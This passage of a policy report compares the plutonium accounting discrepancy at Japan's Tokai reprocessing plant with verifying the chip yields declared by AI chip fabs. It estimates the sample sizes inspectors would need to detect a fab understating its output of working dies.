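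Inspectors can find some systematic errors before production begins. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes one at Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to recover plutonium and uranium. The plant measures the dissolved fuel in a tank from the pressure of air bubbled through tubes in the liquid. During trials without radioactive material, the operator discovered that metal sheaths around the tubes trapped the air and gave false pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost, even though Japanese engineers had earlier built an exact copy of the tank to study how well the measurements worked.

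### The plutonium shortfall at Tokai

A discrepancy built up over 25 years at an older reprocessing plant in Tokai, which opened in 1977 and extracted about 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from roughly 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel. In January 2003, Japan's government announced that the total was 206 kg less than it should have been, but denied that anyone had illicitly removed the material (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The shortfall was about 3% of the plutonium extracted. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that it was enough for 25 nuclear bombs.

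The discrepancy arose before the plutonium was extracted, although newspapers described it as a shortfall in extracted plutonium. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), the Japanese science ministry's report on the Tokai reprocessing plant's accounts, describes a disagreement between two figures for the incoming plutonium. The power stations used computer models of their reactors to calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contained, and the reprocessing plant measured the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. Nuclear accountants call the gap a shipper/receiver difference. It is separate from material unaccounted for (MUF), which covers only a plant's own figures.

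The 206 kg had accumulated by September 2002, at an average of about 8 kg a year. That is the same as the goal amount in the IAEA's mixed-oxide plant example. In April 2003, after further work with the IAEA and the plant's operator, the ministry published this breakdown:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Undissolved residue that went to waste tanks without passing the measuring point | 106 kg |
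| Radioactive decay between the power stations and the measuring point | 29 kg |
| Plutonium stuck to discarded fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| No specific explanation | 59 kg |

The largest item came from washing the filters that cleaned the dissolved fuel. The wash liquid carried undissolved particles to the tanks for highly radioactive waste, bypassing the tank in which the plant measured its incoming plutonium. Better analysis found 94 kg of plutonium in the waste tanks, and the plant had already sent another 17 kg to be turned into glass. The total was about 110 kg, of which 4 kg had passed through the measuring tank first.

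The other explanations were simpler. A neutron detector developed by the operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory measured 12 kg more in the discarded cladding than the accounts showed. The accounts had allowed for radioactive decay since 1994, but not for the 29 kg that had decayed before then.

The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given measurement and calculation errors. The IAEA confirmed the revised figures. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry pointed to the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces. This difficulty remained after the Tokai case, and the journal of AESJ, Japan's atomic energy society, later published an article on a committee that investigated why calculated and measured amounts might differ for fuel sent to Rokkasho.

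Two of the explanations, the waste and the cladding, accounted for 118 kg of plutonium that had reached the plant but was missing from its measured receipts. That was about 1.7% of what arrived. By the ministry's account, an honest plant had understated its receipts by nearly the same percentage as the invented fab understates each of its figures.

### Noticing the gap and explaining it

Anyone who kept a running total could see a persistent discrepancy of 3% grow. It was harder to decide whether the discrepancy was too large to be an honest error. Ehinger and Johnson report that when the IAEA introduced monthly accounting at Tokai in 1991, the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors was a major problem.

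The plant's measurements were probably not the main obstacle. Current target values for an older plant imply a systematic error of about 0.35% in measuring the incoming plutonium, after combining the errors in tank volume, sampling and chemical analysis. With an error of that size, inspectors could reliably detect a discrepancy of about 1.1%. But the plant compared its measurements with reactor calculations, and studies of Tokai's records found a different bias for each type of reactor. The IAEA eventually adopted a method that compares the reprocessing plant's data with the fuel manufacturer's data and leaves out the reactor's figures.

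WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argued that inspectors would find it difficult to distinguish a 1% diversion at Rokkasho from routine accounting discrepancies. At full capacity, 1% would be about 90 kg of plutonium a year. The target values give this argument some support. For a new plant with the best tanks, they imply a systematic error of about 0.3% in measuring the incoming plutonium. The smallest discrepancy inspectors could reliably detect would then be about 1%, even before allowing for errors in measuring the output. Repeated calibration could lower that limit, and the IAEA also uses methods other than accounting.

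Explaining the discrepancy at Tokai took much longer than noticing it. The IAEA began an improvement plan for the plant in 1987 to address 28 needs. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plan revealed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough and had contributed little or nothing to its early design. This was despite having an inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant was running.

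The IAEA and Japan did not agree on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003) reports that the results, which the IAEA gave Japan in 1998, did not match the operator's declarations. While the plant was shut from 1997 to 2000, the IAEA, the authorities and the operator studied better ways to prepare and analyse samples. Japan took another three years to correct its accounts. The ministry said it regretted the delay and would respond faster in future.

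The accounts alone could not have ruled out falsification. If somebody had taken 106 kg of plutonium before it reached the measuring tank, the shipper/receiver difference would have been the same. Inspectors could dismiss that possibility because they found the 106 kg in the waste. They never found the last 59 kg, which is more than seven times the goal amount of 8 kg. An error of 0.9% could plausibly explain it, but that does not prove that nobody took any. The IAEA's conclusion that there had been no diversion also relied on cameras and other surveillance, inspections, checks of the plant's design and access to look for undeclared activities.

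### How far the comparison extends to fabs

Inspectors who copy the operator's measurement procedure can also copy its errors. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA discovered that the operator filtered its samples before analysing them, which removed undissolved particles of fuel. Anyone else who analysed the filtered samples would also have missed the plutonium in those particles. The most direct parallel at a fab is yield measurement, where inspectors who re-tested wafers with the fab's own test program would run the same risk.

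A dispute over yield could also resemble the one at Tokai. If inspectors found 2% more working dies than the fab declared, the fab could blame the inspectors' calibration, the temperature during the test or differences between probes. Each explanation might be partly true, as several were at Tokai, and investigating them could take months. The biases varied by reactor type, which suggests that inspectors should keep separate error records for each chip design, because a tester could be accurate for one design and slightly wrong for another.

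Tokai's operator had to record the contents of a moving process at a single moment each month, and inspectors had limited time to verify the figures. A fab that runs day and night would have the same difficulty counting its work in progress, because a wafer lot that moves during the count could be counted twice or not at all.

Counting wafers is much easier than measuring plutonium in solution, some of which sticks to equipment where instruments cannot easily measure it. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported a separate case at Tokai, in which 154 pounds (70 kg) of plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line. Wafers don't dissolve, decay or build up in pipes, and each can carry its own number. A discrepancy of 0.9% was acceptable at Tokai, but in the invented fab it would mean 90 missing wafers a month, and inspectors could ask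 what had happened to each one.

Because dies can be tested individually, a disagreement about a wafer is easier to resolve than one about a tank of plutonium solution. The fab and the inspectors can identify the dies that passed one test and failed the other, then retest those dies on a third machine. Two laboratories that disagree about the solution can take new samples, but they can't trace the disagreement to specific items in the tank.

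Commercial records may be more useful for chips than they are for plutonium today. The IAEA first inspected the West Valley reprocessing plant in New York in 1969. The plant's customers often sent independent agents to watch the measurements, because the results determined the financial settlement. The IAEA based some of its procedures on theirs. A chip buyer outside the control of the fab's government would also have a financial reason to count the working dies it receives.

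Physical evidence would probably not last as long at a fab as it did at Tokai, where most of the plutonium that had bypassed the measuring tank was still in the waste tanks when inspectors sampled them, nearly two decades after the plant opened. A fab could cut up a disputed wafer and ship its dies within weeks. An agreement would therefore need to let inspectors hold the wafers they tested, uncut and sealed, until both sides settled any disagreement about the yield.

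## Fab data and the sample sizes they imply

Manufacturers seldom publish their yields, and no public record of fab measurements compares with the IAEA's database. The most detailed figures come from physics laboratories that ordered custom chips from commercial foundries (fabs that make other organisations' designs) and tested the wafers themselves. Like an inspector, these laboratories measured somebody else's output with their own equipment. But their chips are simpler than AI chips and often use older processes, so their results are only a rough guide to an AI chip fab.

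### Measuring yield from outside

Inspectors can count the candidate dies on a wafer from a photograph, but they need an electrical test to find out which ones work. The tester makes contact through a probe card, a set of fine needles that press on a die's metal pads. The tester sends in signals, compares the output with what the design should produce, and records a pass or a fail for each position. Engineers call the full set of results a wafer map. If a fab declared the map of every wafer, inspectors could test some of the wafers themselves and compare their results with the declared maps die by die.

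Semiconductor Engineering's *Managing Wafer Retest* describes practical limits on re-testing dies. Dirt on the probe needles and oxide on the pads raise contact resistance, which can make a working die fail. Each touch also scrapes the pad, and too many touches can crack it or damage the circuits underneath. A die may receive three to six touches in normal production, and some industries, such as carmaking, restrict the number. Inspectors who re-test good dies would use part of that allowance. They would also need a probe card for each chip design, and a replacement card commonly takes six months to arrive.

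*Quality Assurance and Quality Control of the 26 m² SiPM production* (DarkSide-20k Collaboration, 2024) reports tests of 1,360 wafers of light sensors for a dark matter detector. The testing machine cooled each wafer to 77 kelvin (−196 °C), took nearly three hours per wafer, and could handle at most 25 wafers a week. Inspectors testing at room temperature would not need the cooling, but their chips would be more complex to test.

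Each of these wafers holds 268 potentially working sensors. The clamp holding the wafer blocked four of them, so the collaboration calculated the yield from the other 264. It built the untested four into larger units and tested those units instead. Over 1,400 production wafers, the wafer-test figures therefore leave out 5,600 sensors. A fab could leave out AI dies in the same way, so inspectors should check that the tested and untested dies add up to the full die count.

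Many processors also carry an identifier, which the fab writes into one-time fuses during wafer testing. According to nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the identifier typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Somebody with electrical access could corrupt the identifier by blowing more fuses, but could not change it to a value of their choice. Finding even one working chip whose identifier belonged to a die the fab had declared faulty would show that the fab's record was false. However, a cheater would probably keep such chips where inspectors could not reach them.

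### How well a second test repeats the first

Some good dies fail a test but pass a retest. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology’s Growing Role In Reducing False Defects* quotes Jack Lewis of Modus Test, who considers a recovery of about a quarter of a percent on retest "about as robust as it gets". He could mean a quarter of a percent of the rejects or of everything tested. In a fab with a 60% yield, the second meaning implies 2.5 times as many recovered dies. Much of his experience is with packaged chips in sockets, so the rate for wafers may be different.

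The recovery rate depends heavily on why a die failed. The patent *Systems and methods for reducing testing times on integrated circuit dies* describes engineers who retest only the types of failure that have often recovered in the past, such as 25% of the time or more. A die with a short circuit will almost never recover, but one that failed because of a dirty probe needle often will.

Other dies are on the border between working and failing. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (Ashmanskas, Botte and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a chip for the ATLAS particle detector at CERN. On one wafer, some dies failed a memory test intermittently at 1.10 volts, and the number of errors changed from run to run. The dies always passed the same test at 1.20 volts.

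Probe cards can add a systematic error. A card often tests several dies at once, each at its own site on the card. Teslence Technology, a company that sells a retest method, warns in its 2019 slides that retesting a die at the same site can repeat a false failure. If one site out of 16 wrongly failed 8% of the good dies it touched, a measured yield of 60% would fall by 0.3 percentage points. Inspectors could reduce this error by shifting the card so that different sites touch each die.

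The fab and the inspectors also have to follow the same rule for retests. *On-Chip Test Infrastructure Design for Optimal Multi-Site Testing of System Chips* (2007) notes that many companies retest devices that failed only the check of their electrical contacts. *Characterization and quality control test of a gigabit cable receiver ASIC (GBCR2)* (2021) describes giving each failed chip up to two more checks, because the socket did not always make good contact. Retesting only the failures makes the final yield higher than a single test would give. If retests recover 1% of the rejects, they add 0.4 points to a yield of 60%. Inspectors who tested every die only once would then measure a yield about 0.4 points too low, which would hide a third of a 1.2-point understatement.

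An inspectorate would want a study that separately measured the variation caused by testers, circuit boards, sockets and chips. Semiconductor Engineering reports that such studies are difficult because the equipment is scarce. There appears to be no published figure for how closely two independent testers agree on the yield of an AI chip.

The DarkSide sensors provide a partial comparison, because the foundry measured some of them at room temperature before the DarkSide-20k Collaboration tested them at 77 kelvin. More than 99% of the dies that met the limits at room temperature also met them when cold. But so few dies failed that the collaboration could not conclude that the room-temperature test was good enough to identify the bad ones. We can therefore infer little from these results about how often rejected dies would pass a second test.

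### How much honest yields vary

The closest published match to the invented fab is the production run of a large chip for an earlier ATLAS upgrade. *Characterization of the FE-I4B pixel readout chip production run* (Backhaus, 2013) gives a preliminary mean yield of 60 ± 2% for 30 wafers. Most wafers yielded between 48% and 73%, but three were much lower and one reached 83%. If the ±2% is the standard error of the mean, the standard deviation between wafers was 2 × √30, or about 11 percentage points.

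On a wafer with 60 dies, chance alone would produce less variation than that. If each die independently had a 60% chance of working, the standard deviation of a wafer's yield would be √(0.6 × 0.4/60), or 6.32 percentage points. Real defects tend to cluster, and conditions change between wafers, so *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* treats fault density as a random quantity that varies within a wafer, between wafers and between batches.

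Yields also varied more among the DarkSide wafers than chance would explain. The median was 93.2%, and half the interquartile range was 2.5 points. For a normal distribution, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, compared with 1.5 if the 264 dies failed independently.

Variation within a wafer matters if inspectors test only part of it. Ashmanskas and colleagues found more failures near the edge, whereas *Quality Control for the LGAD sensors* (2026) reports no significant effect of position on sensor yield across 22 wafers. In *Characterisation of the first wafer-scale prototype for the ALICE ITS3 upgrade* (2025), odd-numbered wafers had more power-related failures than even-numbered ones, apparently because the two groups were processed slightly differently. An inspector who took every second wafer would have got a misleading average, so choosing wafers and positions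 at random is safer.

A fab's true yield can also change quickly. In *Who Is Leading The 2nm Process Race?*, LaPedus quotes an analyst who put the yield of Intel's 18A process at 55%, up from 50% a quarter earlier, a gain of nearly 1.7 points a month. A fab improving at this rate could hide 1.2 points by declaring the yield it had three weeks earlier. Inspectors therefore could not use last quarter's yield as a standard and would have to draw their sample from the same month as the declaration.

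A yield for one product also could not be applied to another, because yield falls exponentially as die area increases, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². By the simplest formula, a process that yields 40% on the larger die would yield 58% on the smaller.

Like the outside estimates of Huawei's output, press reports on AI chip yields are too imprecise to use as a check. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* (Tsai and Li, February 2025) cited a Financial Times report that put the chip's yield near 40%. Three months later, *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (TechNode, 2025) reported the bank Mizuho's estimate of about 30%. For AI memory, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cited a Reuters report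 that 20% to 30% of the Chinese manufacturer CXMT's chips work, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. None of these reports gives the variation in yield between wafers, which inspectors would need to plan a sample.

### Which dies count as good

Yield depends on the stage at which it is measured. *The D0 Silicon Microstrip Tracker* (2010) describes tests of 155 wafers with 148 usable dies each. Of these dies, 77% passed the digital tests and 64% also passed the analogue and other electrical tests. A visual inspection after the wafers were cut up reduced the yield to 61%. If the agreement called for the yield after electrical tests, a fab that declared the yield after visual inspection would understate the required figure by nearly 5% without recording a false result.

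Test limits are even more open to dispute. The largest source of rejects in Backhaus's production run was a rule that no more than 0.2% of a chip's 26,880 pixels could fail any test. The team had inherited the rule from an earlier detector. Chips that failed it could still be useful for research, and the team graded some of them "yellow".

Small changes in test conditions can have a similar effect. Ashmanskas and colleagues traced the failures in their chip to a design flaw that made it sensitive to voltage. Two wafers from a bad lot had yields of about 2% at 1.175 volts and more than 80% at 1.25 volts. The foundry had tested its own structures on the wafers before shipping, and these were within their limits. The foundry and its customer could therefore have honestly given very different accounts of the same wafers.

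Nine wafers from better lots are more relevant to a small understatement. Lowering the test voltage from 1.225 to 1.200 volts reduced their average yield by 1.6 points, from 89.4% to 87.8%, so a 25-millivolt change would understate output by 1.8%. Raising the voltage from 1.225 to 1.25 volts made almost no difference. Inspectors could test a few wafers over a range of voltages and set the official test voltage where yield no longer changes, if the chip is meant to operate there.

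A fab might object that the inspectors' test is too lenient. Production tests miss some faulty chips, called test escapes. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) treats exhaustive test patterns under many conditions as the most accurate way to identify defective chips, but says this can cost too much for large industrial designs. A die that passes the inspectors' shorter test could therefore still be faulty. The objection would be more convincing if the fab could name another test that the die failed.

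Partly defective dies are another source of disagreement. Manufacturers can switch off a faulty section of a processor and sell the rest as a lower grade. Ashmanskas and colleagues put fully working chips in category A and chips with minor faults in category B. The final yield was 85.88% for category A and 89.94% for both together. A fab with these yields that declared only category A would leave out 4.5% of its usable chips. An agreement should therefore require a count for each grade, with test limits that the fab cannot change after the wafers are finished.

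Semiconductor Engineering's *Digging Much Deeper With Unit Retest* notes that manufacturers have long used retests to find more parts for a particular grade, such as low-power chips. A die can therefore move between grades after its first test. The declaration would need to give each die's final grade, and inspectors would need to know about later changes.

### Sample sizes for a 2% understatement

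The invented fab again makes 10,000 wafers a month with a true yield of 60%, but each wafer now has 60 candidate dies instead of 50. It therefore makes 360,000 good dies a month from 600,000 candidates. It declares a yield of 58.8%, or 352,800 good dies, and hides 7,200. It reports its wafer outs and die count correctly. Inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the understatement and, if their test can give false alarms, no more than a 5% chance of one.

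If the fab declares only its average yield, inspectors must test complete wafers and compare their average with 58.8%. The gap is 1.2 points. If dies fail independently, wafer yields vary by 6.32 points and the sample is

(3.29 × 6.32 / 1.2)² = 300.2

or 301 wafers. Assuming a scatter of 10 points instead raises it to 752. Backhaus's data support the higher assumption, and a scatter of 11 points would require about 900. At the speed of the DarkSide machine, 752 wafers would take 30 weeks. These figures also assume a tester with no systematic error. With a systematic error of 0.3 points, the formula gives about 2,300 wafers instead of 752.

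If the fab declares a yield for each wafer, the real differences between wafers cancel out and only test errors remain. If a single wafer's measured yield differs from the fab's figure by a random error of 1.5 points (about one die in 60), the required sample is 17 wafers without systematic error and 53 with a systematic error of 0.3 points. With this systematic error, the smallest reliably detectable understatement is 0.99 points, or 1.6% of the true yield.

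These sample sizes are slightly too small because a fab can hide only whole dies. To hide 7,200 dies on 10,000 wafers, it could omit one good die from 72% of the wafers and none from the rest. This adds variation to the differences and raises the required sample sizes from 17 to 19 and from 53 to 59.

The 1.5-point random error is an assumption. It would arise if about 1.35% of dies gave different results in the two tests, equally often in each direction. If the rate were 0.25%, as in one reading of Lewis's remark, the random error would fall to 0.65 points. About five wafers would then be enough if there were no systematic error.

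The systematic error of 0.3 points is more doubtful. In the nine better wafers that Ashmanskas and colleagues tested, a voltage error of about 5 millivolts would shift the measured yield by that much, if yield changed in proportion to voltage. The chip's regulator could adjust its voltage only in steps of about 28 millivolts. Testing at voltages where yield stays constant would avoid this problem, but not those caused by a faulty probe card or a disputed limit.

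### Testing only the rejected dies

Inspectors can avoid most of these errors if the fab declares which dies failed. The invented fab's declaration contains 247,200 rejects, of which 7,200 actually work. That is 2.9% of the rejects. If an honest reject never passes a second test, the number of dies that inspectors need to test is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0291) = 101.4

or 102 dies chosen at random. A single pass exposes the understatement. By comparison, re-testing 17 complete wafers means testing 1,020 dies.

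This pass-fail test needs so few dies because the understatement is small only on average. The declaration is completely wrong for each hidden die, because the fab has recorded a working die as a failure. In the terms used for nuclear material, a bias defect in a wafer's yield becomes a gross defect in a die's record. Sampling only rejects also reduces the number of dies needed, since hidden dies are 2.9% of rejects but only 1.2% of all dies. If inspectors sampled from all 600,000 candidates, they would need to test 249 dies.

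However, dies that an honest fab rejected do sometimes pass. If 1% of them did, an inspector who tested 102 dies and raised an alarm if any passed would accuse an honest fab 64% of the time. At that rate, inspectors would have to test 302 dies and raise an alarm only if seven or more passed. If 0.25% passed, they would have to test 198 dies and raise an alarm if three or more passed.

A much higher pass rate among honest rejects would make this approach less attractive. At 5%, inspectors would need to sample about 830 dies. At 25%, they would need nearly 4,400, and they would also have to know the honest rate very accurately, because the hidden dies would raise the observed pass rate only from 25% to 27.2%.

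Sampling each type of failure separately would help. Suppose 24,000 of the honest rejects failed because of poor contact, and 25% of these would pass a second test. If the fab put all 7,200 hidden dies in this group, the pass rate would rise to 42%, and a sample of about 80 dies from the group would be enough to detect the rise. Inspectors would need to sample the other groups as well, or the fab could put the hidden dies there. They could also require the fab to retest contact failures before declaring them, which would lower the honest pass rate.

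Inspectors also need to test more rejects when the true yield is lower, because a 2% understatement then hides fewer good dies among many more rejects. They need to test about 350 rejects at a yield of 30%, close to Mizuho's estimate for the 910C, and 19 at a yield of 90%. Both figures assume that no correctly rejected die passes the test.

### Wafers from the same lot

The sample sizes assume that inspectors choose wafers or dies at random from the whole month's output. Testing several wafers from each of a few lots would be more convenient but less informative, because wafers from the same lot often resemble one another. Ashmanskas and colleagues tested two wafers from a bad lot, and both had a yield of about 38% at 1.20 volts, while the wafers from other lots had yields between 80% and 94%. An inspector who had tested one of the bad-lot wafers would have learned very little from the other.

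The DarkSide-20k Collaboration found that differences between lots accounted for 37% of the variation in the voltage at which its sensors start to conduct heavily, and 62% of the variation in an internal resistance. Yield differed little between most lots, so neither figure applies directly to it. For illustration, assume that differences between lots account for 37% of the variance in the invented fab's wafer yields.

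With a total scatter of 10 points and only an average to check, the number of wafers depends on how inspectors spread them over the 400 lots:

| How inspectors choose wafers | Wafers needed |
|---|---|
| One or two from every lot | About 450 |
| At random from the whole month | About 700 |
| Five from each selected lot | About 1,050 |
| Ten from each selected lot | About 1,800 |

The random sample is 700 wafers instead of 752 because this calculation accounts for the finite number of wafers. Sampling wafers from every lot requires the fewest wafers because differences between lots then add no sampling error.

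Wafer-by-wafer comparisons remove real differences between lots, but not test errors that a whole lot shares, such as those from a dirty probe card. If such errors made up 37% of the random variance and inspectors took five wafers from each lot, they would need 42 wafers instead of 17.

The test of rejected dies can also fail if inspectors sample too few lots. If the fab hid all 7,200 dies in 40 of its 400 lots and inspectors took their 102 rejects from only five lots, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five was among the 40, so the detection probability would be at most 41%. Drawing the 102 dies at random from the full list of rejects restores the probability to 95%.

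### Understatements of 1% and 5%

A 1% understatement hides 3,600 dies a month, and a 5% understatement hides 18,000. The table gives the sample sizes for random selection, assuming no systematic error except where stated.

| Test and assumption | 1% understatement | 2% understatement | 5% understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield, dies fail independently | 1,203 wafers | 301 wafers | 49 wafers |
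| Average yield, 10-point scatter | 3,007 wafers | 752 wafers | 121 wafers |
| Each wafer's yield, no systematic error | 68 wafers | 17 wafers | 3 wafers |
| Each wafer's yield, 0.3-point systematic error | Impossible | 53 wafers | 4 wafers |
| Rejected dies, honest rejects never pass | 202 dies | 102 dies | 42 dies |
| Rejected dies, 1% of honest rejects pass | About 840 dies | 302 dies | 78 dies |

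If there is no systematic error, halving the understatement from 2% to 1% quadruples the number of wafers needed. If honest rejects never pass, the number of rejected dies needed only doubles, because the inspectors are looking for individual false records and there are half as many to find. If 1% of honest rejects pass, the number of rejected dies needed nearly triples.

For detecting a 1% understatement, the choice of test matters more than the sample size. A wafer-by-wafer comparison cannot reliably detect it if the systematic error is 0.3 points, and a comparison of averages needs about a third of the month's production even with a perfect tester. Testing rejects is still practical because it needs only about 840 dies, the number of rejects from 34 or 35 wafers. However, it requires knowing what share of rejects would pass at an honest fab. If that share were assumed to be 1% but were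 really 2%, an honest fab would usually fail the test.

### Keeping the rejected dies

Inspectors can re-test rejected dies only if the fab has kept them. *On-Chip Test Infrastructure Design for Optimal Multi-Site Testing of System Chips* reports that, in high-volume production, manufacturers often discard faulty devices without analysing them and can stop a test at the first failure to save time. A fab that did both would have no rejected dies for inspectors to re-test and only a brief record of why each die failed. An agreement would have to require fabs to store rejected dies, as with scrapped wafers, until inspectors had taken their sample.

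The invented fab declares 247,200 rejects each month, a manageable quantity that takes up the same area as 4,120 whole wafers. Re-testing them also uses up no saleable chips, whereas re-testing good dies leaves extra marks on their contact pads.

If the rejects stayed in position after the fab cut up the wafer, their locations would have to match the declared map. A missing reject would count as a defect, just as a reject that passed would, so the same sample of 102 would catch a fab that had removed the 7,200 good dies. The fab might fill the gaps with faulty dies from other wafers. Identifiers could expose this, but a die that failed early might never have received one. Photographs of the uncut wafer might help if the replacements had different scratches or marks.

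Seals would also reduce the benefit of cheating, because the fab could not use good dies it had recorded as rejects while they remained in a sealed store. After the checks, inspectors could watch the fab destroy the stored dies, or count as output any reject that passes and put it under the same controls as other chips. They would then not need to prove that the fab had intended to hide a particular die, although a high pass rate would still call for an investigation.

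Similar rules would have to apply to packaging. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites an estimate that about 75% of 910C chips survive packaging. If the true figure were 75% and a packaging plant declared 73.5%, the plant would hide 2% of the finished chips even though the fab's declarations were accurate. A failed package is harder to replace with blank silicon, since it may contain several dies and memory stacks, but inspectors would still have to test it before anyone threw it away.
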